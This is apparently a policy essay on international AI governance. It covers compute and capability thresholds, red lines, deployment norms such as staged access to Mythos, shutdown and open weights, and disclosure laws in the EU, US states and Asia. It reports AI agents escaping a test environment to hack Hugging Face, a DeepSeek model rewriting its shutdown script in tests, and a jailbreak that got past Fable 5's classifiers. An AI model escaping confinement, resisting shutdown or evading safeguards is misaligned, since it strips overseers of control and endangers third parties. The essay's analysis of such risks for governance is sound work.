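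In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Lower loss usually means a stronger model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Kaplan replied that loss is useful for forecasting but would make a bad limit on its own, because it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

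A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no effect on its revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. And a limit might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. His evidence is preliminary. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less in automated tests, but the best-behaved one was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

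### The size of the developer

A rule based on company size avoids arguments about individual models. It also spares start-ups, because the leading companies are now so much bigger. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Such a company would stay above a spending threshold even if its algorithms improved.

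Revenue is a worse measure than spending. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would escape SB 53's strictest duties, however capable its model. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill avoids this problem by covering anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The bill has no compute threshold.

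Both versions of the size test miss a small company that distils a strong model cheaply and publishes the weights. This is a serious gap in an international agreement, because the company may be in a country that has no rules of its own. A company's size is a better guide to whether it can afford to follow a rule than to whether its models are dangerous.

### What the model can do

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, measured by testing, above which a rule applies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model helps people develop a biological weapon. Novices simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The developer decides beforehand how much help would be intolerable without further safeguards.

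A capability threshold tracks the danger itself, so it still works as training gets cheaper. It would cover a dangerous distilled model and exclude a huge but harmless one. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, and by then thieves could steal it or staff could already be using it. A small developer may also lack the biologists to run the test. Any agreement built on capability thresholds also depends on reliable tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

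Some legal texts set the level in terms of harm instead. Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Tests don't measure deaths, so someone has to infer the risk of a disaster from test scores. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk at a similar level, which is probably why it didn't cover the hacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that omission a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

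### Red lines

Red lines prohibit certain outcomes and apply to every model, large or small. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a list in Beijing in March 2024. It states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss without human direction. No system should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it can do any of these things. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines did not set a final list, but its organisers offered examples, some of which banned particular uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

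Critics object that these lines are vague, and two cases support this objection. In a hypothetical case, a model writes most of the training code for its successor, and an engineer approves each change without reading it closely. The model has human approval to help improve AI, but that approval means little. In a real case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents plainly could attack a real company without human direction, but whether they crossed the 2024 line depends on what counts as serious loss, which the statement does not define.

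Supporters of red lines can reply that prohibitions often begin in general terms and become precise later, through technical standards and decisions on particular cases. A ban on helping to build biological weapons could adopt the novice experiment as its test, with an agreed limit on how much a model may raise the success rate. Some lines are already clear and require no measurement of the AI involved. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

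The reply works well for bans on uses and for abilities that someone can test, but less well for a phrase like "unduly increase its power", because people disagree about what is undue and better measurement would not settle that. A regulator also cannot tell from a red line which of thousands of models to examine, so it still needs another rule to trigger the testing.

### Lowering the line or testing the model

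Because the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, an agreement could lower its compute threshold on a schedule. Developers could plan for the changes, and governments would not have to renegotiate the threshold every year. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and fell sixfold a year would be 2.8×10²⁴ after two years. If the compute needed for the ability actually fell 20-fold a year, a model could by then reach it with about an eleventh of that amount, and the threshold would not cover it. If the compute needed fell only fourfold a year, the threshold would cover models trained with less than half of what the ability requires. After three years the threshold would be 4.6×10²³, which the cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would pass in about 32 hours. A schedule like this soon covers many harmless models. Some draft treaties go further and cap training compute outright, which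 makes an error in either direction more serious.

Capability tests don't depend on a guess about efficiency, but something has to trigger them. The most workable design is probably a low compute threshold above which a developer must notify a regulator and run a short set of tests. Heavier duties would depend on the results. This would also answer much of Sacks's objection, since a small company with a harmless model would pay for the tests and little more. The threshold would still miss models below it. Government institutes can test open-weight models without permission, but a closed model below the threshold would escape government testing unless its developer volunteered it or an employee spoke up.

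States would do better to put whatever compute threshold they choose in an annex that a technical body can revise than in the treaty text. Ratification can take a year or more, and by the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given ability falls at least sixfold in that time.

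## Norms on when and how a model may be deployed

Six norms about deployment have attracted serious support, although no treaty contains any of them. The table states each one as a rule.

| Norm | The rule | Who has endorsed it | Who has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | Test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it | The Seoul companies; the governments behind the Call for Control, which want mandatory tests; the US, as a voluntary practice | The US, as a legal duty; China did not sign the Call for Control |
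| Widen access in stages | Give a dangerous model to vetted defenders first, and to the public only once its safeguards are strong enough | Anthropic and OpenAI, in practice; the US, as an option for developers | Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call asks for it |
| Hold back | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a set limit | The 20 Seoul companies; signers of the EU's code of practice | DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join at Seoul; the Paris Call sets no limit |
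| Keep an off switch | Be able to shut a model down, including in training and internal use | Signers of the Paris Call | US, China, Google, Meta |
| Same rules inside | Meet the same conditions before staff use a model as before customers do | Nobody in full; the Paris Call and California's SB 53 cover parts of it | The US order of June 2026 sets no condition on internal use |
| Humans in command | A human decides whether to use nuclear weapons; in a broader version, a human takes part in every major military action | US and China | Russia joined neither US-China statement |

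### Testing before release

The American government already tests the leading companies' models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI promised early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. Developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions because safeguards can block answers that a model is able to give.

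President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability, so the order relies on a capability threshold rather than a compute threshold. It also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. OpenAI said it would comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

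The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose its early access to American models.

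The norm also does not define what counts as failing a test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration.

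Anthropic proposes a common scale for *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale might not have changed the decision in June, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

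### Mythos Preview and access in stages

Claude Mythos Preview is the main precedent for widening access in stages. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws because it was so good at understanding and changing software in general, although Anthropic had not built it as a specialised hacking tool. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as many of these as possible before attackers had a similar model.

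Anthropic gave outside organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and nine technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June.

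Europeans complained that they lacked access to Anthropic's most advanced cybersecurity model. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* on 12 May that the European Commission had spent weeks trying to get access and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Leading American banks already had the model. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own cybersecurity model to the Commission, European governments and businesses.

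Anthropic then widened the programme. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join. The next day the company announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. But British banks still lacked access in mid-July. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that a government adviser called this a wake-up call for Britain to build its own AI.

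On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic placed *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests, in front of Fable 5. If a classifier flags a question about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users got nearly the full model. Approved partners got Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards.

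### Whose safety, and whose advantage?

Restricted release can improve safety for more people than those who get the model. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, users of the software in every country benefit. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) suggests that Anthropic's approach could become a norm of responsible disclosure, in which defenders learn of a dangerous ability before attackers do. Security researchers already handle individual software flaws this way, telling the maker before the public.

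But an American bank with Mythos can also search its in-house code, which a French bank without access cannot do. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which have access, also gain commercially because they sell security products. Anthropic did not decide alone who got access. Schaefer reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds, which is a reasonable worry because the model could leak from any organisation that has it. Yet the US Treasury was asking for the model to check its own systems, and The Next Web describes the administration as restrictive towards foreigners and permissive towards itself.

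The gatekeeper's selection criteria are one way to tell the two motives apart. Anthropic says it chose the June partners for what they protect. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The government's order of 12 June restricted access by nationality, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's employees, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. When the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it approved only American organisations. Foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month, though the order had never covered the older Mythos Preview.

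Restricted release began largely as a safety measure, and once the US government took control of it, it also became an advantage for Americans. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, likens the US government's assertion of control to China's. Other countries would have more reason to accept restricted release if whoever controls access published their criteria and applied them to defenders from any allied or neutral country. The executive order lets the government help choose trusted partners but gives no criteria for choosing foreign ones.

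### Holding a model back

The Seoul pledge to hold back dangerous models depends heavily on what counts as deployment, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public but gave it to about 50 organisations. This is consistent with the pledge only if choosing who can use the model counts as a safeguard. That seems fair when the users are few and vetted, but less so as their number grows.

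The company held back a general release for nine weeks. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and said the safeguards were robust enough.

The earlier statement asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and a charitable explanation is that Anthropic got strength by giving up precision. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. It had also doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. But in a brief period of testing, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in launching, decided for itself that this was acceptable.

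Competition weakens the norm further. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restraint by one company alone should therefore be judged as a delay of at most that length. The delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

### Turning a model off

The June order also suggests that a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it worldwide at very short notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

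Cybersecurity defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but wants a transparent process set out in law. The ability to shut a model down does not establish who may order a shutdown or on what evidence, and both matter to a foreign hospital that depends on the model.

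Models may also interfere with attempts to shut them down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The model had access to the script in the test, but a developer can keep the real shutdown mechanism out of a model's reach. Anyone who downloads the weights has to arrange that protection themselves.

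### Open weights, the hard case

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order three days later would have had almost no effect. Staged access would have ended on the first day. The classifiers would have failed too, because they run alongside the model on the provider's servers, and a user with a private copy can leave them out. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall presents the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence that safeguards can do little when they depend on the developer.

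In a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, drive innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Open models also have wide support outside China. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reports in *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) that a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the White House not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta warned against regulating open models too early. These companies have their own interests, since start-ups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

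Since June, European supporters of open models have also been able to argue that the US government cannot switch off a model running on a server in Lyon. The EU's AI Act already exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, and France's Mistral AI has built much of its reputation on open weights. CEPS considers it plausible that open developers will gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputations and market access, and that Europe will use its trade power to shape those practices.

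Beijing has not settled the matter either. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this to mean that the government insists on both but has yet to decide how to balance them. In October China proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now.

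The procedural part of DeepSeek's policy is more promising. Approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. Before deciding whether to publish them, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models. The first comparison makes sense, since publishing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is just as good. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in capability could each pass review and add up to a large one. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because their developers can still monitor and ban users.

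Requiring separate approval to release a model's weights would be a good international norm if it came with a delay. A developer would first host the model, watch how people misuse it and give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Researchers and start-ups would still get the weights, but a few months later. The developer could lose users to a rival that released its weights immediately, so few companies will wait long unless their competitors do the same.

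### The same rules inside the company

Nobody can follow this norm literally, because staff have to use a model to test it. A workable version would require them to test the model in isolation before the company gives it to other employees or lets it run internal systems. The American order does not require even this. Its 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, and a company could use a model internally for six months before that release. The June restrictions on Fable 5 did apply inside Anthropic, but they distinguished between employees by nationality, regardless of what they used the model for.

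In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked another company. The incident is the best argument for the norm but also the hardest case for it, because the harm came from testing itself. A rule about release would not have applied, and a rule requiring tests before internal use would have called for this kind of test. Preventing the harm required effective isolation before the test began.

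Companies can fairly object that identical safeguards would hinder safety research, which needs models that don't refuse. But "the same conditions" can mean the same level of risk rather than the same filters. A model with no safeguards might be acceptable on an isolated machine used by ten researchers, but not if it had access to the company's whole codebase.

### Human command of weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A readout is an official summary of a meeting and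 creates no legal duty. The statement also covers only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would base it on the false report.

The broader version comes from what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the understanding in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military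 AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

Some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow. This would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not one that covers only major operations. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "control", the word used in 2024. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour from a list drawn up by an AI system is involved in every strike, but has an average of 18 seconds to consider each.

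The American government has resisted a similar limit from a supplier. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Pentagon may have objected mainly to a company setting the terms, and might accept the same limit from a president. Bessent's account does not make clear whether Trump has set such a limit for anything smaller than a major operation.

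## What developers must disclose about capabilities

Outsiders can't apply these deployment norms unless they know what a model can do, and the developer finds out first. Disclosure rules differ in what the developer must reveal, to whom, when, and in how much detail. One company might announce on release day that its model is good at hacking, while another sends every test result to a regulator and tells nobody else. Both have disclosed capabilities. A hospital could act only on the public announcement, but that announcement gives an inspector no test results to check.

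Capability disclosures have four main audiences. The public needs a plain warning in time to act on it. A regulator needs enough of the underlying evidence to challenge the developer's conclusions. An outside evaluator needs access to the model itself, preferably in a version without safeguards. Another state wants to know how the model compares with its own models and defences, which is information its intelligence services would also seek.

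### Abilities, tendencies, safeguards and plans

A developer can describe four different things, and an honest account of one can mislead readers about the others. The figures below are invented.

| Subject | How the statement might read | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Given a new security patch, the model writes a working attack in 60% of attempts." | Whether it would attack unasked, and whether users can get this help |
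| Tendency | "In 2% of test runs the model left the network we had confined it to." | How much damage it could do outside |
| Safeguards | "Our filters block 99% of requests for attack code." | What the model can do for the other 1%, or for a thief who has the weights |
| Safety plan | "We will not release a model at our 'critical' level." | Whether this model has reached that level |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists 14 kinds of capability, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, separately from ten "propensities", such as lawlessness and colluding with other AI systems. It treats a model's tools and access as another separate source of risk.

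Developers most often confuse what a model can do with what its safeguards allow. For example, a model that refuses a hacking request may still be able to carry it out. Under the Code, developers should therefore compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully *elicited* the model, meaning they have worked to bring out everything it can do.

### The European Union: a full report to one office

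The AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although the deadline for models already on sale by then is August 2027. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against model developers began on schedule.

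The Act states the duties briefly and the Code fills in the detail. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes two main documents. One is the *framework*, its safety plan, which defines risk tiers by what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier would require. In it, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer approves the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, then gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

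The *Model Report* covers a particular model. The developer has to include:

- all test results that bear on serious risks, with the method, the scoring and a comparison with human performance where one exists
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the reasons why it considers the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would stop holding
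- its safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- in outline, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples matter because a developer that picked its own examples could choose flattering ones. The report also has to describe how the developer wants the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which requests it should refuse. Readers can then compare the tendencies the developer intended with those testers found.

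The public gets much less, since signers publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. A separate chapter of the Code covers more ordinary documentation, which developers give to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025).

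According to the European Commission, the AI Office had been receiving information and discussing it with developers for a year before enforcement began. But few people are available to read it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. They receive updates as well as first reports, because a developer must normally revise the report on its most capable model at least every six months.

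Developers do not have to send such a report to the US government, because federal testing is voluntary. An American developer that has signed the Code must therefore tell the EU more about its model than it must tell its own government.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

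A "summary" can be very short. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the disclosure of testing among the requirements that lawmakers dropped from the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53. A Californian reader may therefore learn that a company judged a risk acceptable without learning the scores behind the decision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that, unlike California, New York requires risk summaries from all frontier developers, not only large ones, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with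 the state before operating a frontier model there. New York's financial regulator also has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could require more detail without passing another law.

Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that large developers must undergo independent audits starting in 2028.

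No federal law had overridden these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to override them. One, a bipartisan House draft, would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

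### South Korea, China and the OECD questionnaire

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The developer of a system above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act lets the ministry decide the details of the submission and does not require the developer to publish the submission. The act also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

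China's rules focus on different risks. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the cyberspace regulator. The main technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden content, discrimination and the infringement of people's rights. Regulators can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content, which identify its origin but don't describe the model's capabilities.

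The OECD's voluntary questionnaire for the Hiroshima process covers subjects such as how companies find risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers describe a company's general practices, so a reader can find out how a developer tests for hacking ability but not necessarily how its latest model scored.

### A worked case: a model that is good at hacking

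Suppose a large developer plans to sell a new model worldwide. Two months before release, its testers find that a moderately skilled hacker can use the model to break into systems that would otherwise be far too difficult for them. The model is above every compute threshold, and the developer has signed the EU's Code. The table shows what the developer must disclose to each audience if it releases the model.

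| Regime | What it must write | Who reads it | By when | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A Model Report with the hacking tests, samples, safeguards and reasons for proceeding | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Release day, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees | From the Office's copy, only what national-security law requires |
| California | A transparency report summarising catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public | Before or at release | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
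| New York, from January 2027 | A similar report, plus a disclosure statement | The public; the state regulator | Before release | Trade secrets, cybersecurity and national-security details |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | A published framework; audits of it from 2028 | The public; auditors | Each year, for audits | Depends on the document |
| South Korea | The results of its risk assessment and risk reduction | The science ministry | As the ministry directs | The developer need not publish any of it |
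| China | A security assessment and a filing | The cyberspace regulator | Before offering the service to the public | The listed risks are mostly about content, so the hacking results may not come up |
| OECD | Nothing about this model; perhaps a later update to its general answers | The public | No fixed date for this model | Anything, since answering is voluntary |

The EU's 15-day extension applies only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The model could then be on sale for up to three weeks before the Office sees the test results.

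The national security exception could matter more. The American executive order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of hacking ability. If a developer learned the result of such a test, American secrecy law would probably stop it from passing the result to Brussels. The Model Report would then have the least detail on the ability that worries governments most, though the developer would still have to report its own unclassified tests.

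California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap because it counts a cyberattack, however disastrous, only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In this example a human hacker directs the model, so the developer could argue that the finding falls outside the law. The Illinois law is similar. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the law's scope as weapons assistance, autonomous attacks and models that escape their developer's control. The EU's Code is broader because it covers the risk of enabling large-scale attacks, whoever directs them. Most large developers' frameworks cover help to human hackers anyway, so in practice the developer would probably disclose the finding in California too.

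### The same model, used only inside the company

Most of these duties no longer apply if the developer cancels the release and gives the model only to its own engineers. Developers must submit the EU's Model Report when they put a model on the market. A developer must still notify the Commission that it is building such a model, and its framework must take account of models it uses only internally. However, it is unsettled whether the AI Act applies to purely internal deployment.

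EU regulators might learn of the secret model indirectly. If the company already sells an older model, its report on that model must outline the techniques and assets it will use to develop the older model over the next six months, including other AI models. A developer that uses its secret model to improve its public one should therefore mention the secret model, though a high-level description need not reveal that it can hack.

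Only California among these jurisdictions already clearly requires a report on internal use, through confidential quarterly summaries that large developers send to the state. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the public framework must explain how the company governs such use. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule, but even on the quarterly one, a finding made in early January might not reach the state until April, after engineers had used the model for three months. New York's law follows California's, so it should produce much the same pattern.

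South Korea's act defines an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so a model that nobody else uses is probably exempt. China's measures do not apply to companies that offer nothing to the public. The OECD does not ask about particular models. A foreign government would learn of the hacking ability only if the developer or an American agency chose to disclose it.

Whether a developer must disclose a model's capabilities after a limited release depends on the law. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it gives outside testers access to evaluate its model, but it does when it gives 50 organisations access to find flaws in their own software. The EU's duty depends on whether the model is placed on the European market.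 A company that supplied only American partners could argue that it had no duty to disclose anything to the EU, even if the model could break into European hospitals' computer systems.

### The argument for compulsory disclosure

Supporters of compulsory disclosure rely on three premises:

1. Outsiders need information about dangerous abilities.
2. Developers would not volunteer enough of it.
3. Having to publish it changes what developers do.

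People outside AI companies need to know what models can do. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that reporting lets the government monitor and respond when dangerous abilities emerge. Governments are sometimes caught by surprise. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a corporate blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

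Disclosures can also help attackers, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to build an attack is close to a set of instructions. But the public rarely needs that much detail. A hospital needs to know that attackers may now exploit a new flaw within days instead of weeks, so that it can install updates faster, but it doesn't need to see the prompts. Publishing a redacted report and giving the full version only to a designated office solves most of the problem, though an office that holds unredacted reports on every leading model becomes a target for spies. If a model's weights are open, keeping its abilities secret does little good, because attackers can run the tests themselves.

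The premise that developers would not volunteer enough is less certain than it looks, because they already publish a good deal. There is even a theoretical reason to expect them to publish everything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers' suspicion of silence can push sellers to disclose. The seller of the best product reveals its quality, buyers then assume that silent sellers are below average, the best of those reveals its quality too, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

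That result holds only if buyers know the seller has the information and punish silence. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to punish a company for keeping quiet about hacking tests, since the victims of an attack are mostly other people. High ability also attracts customers but worries regulators, so a developer may advertise coding scores and stay vague about hacking scores that reflect much the same skill. Even a company that has pledged transparency may release a model before documenting it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose documentation came three weeks later.

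Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of a new architecture or training method, and the EU's Code calls for this information where it affects the assessment of risk. Test results reveal much less, because a competitor that knows a model's score still has to work out how to match it. The trade-secret objection therefore applies much more strongly to publishing methods than to publishing capabilities. California requires developers that redact material to describe what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. These rules at least make it possible to detect improper redactions later.

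The evidence is weakest for the claim that publication changes behaviour. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the data in 2019, found no convincing effect on illness, and attributed the earlier result largely to a salmonella outbreak. Disclosure may have raised inspection scores more than it improved food safety.

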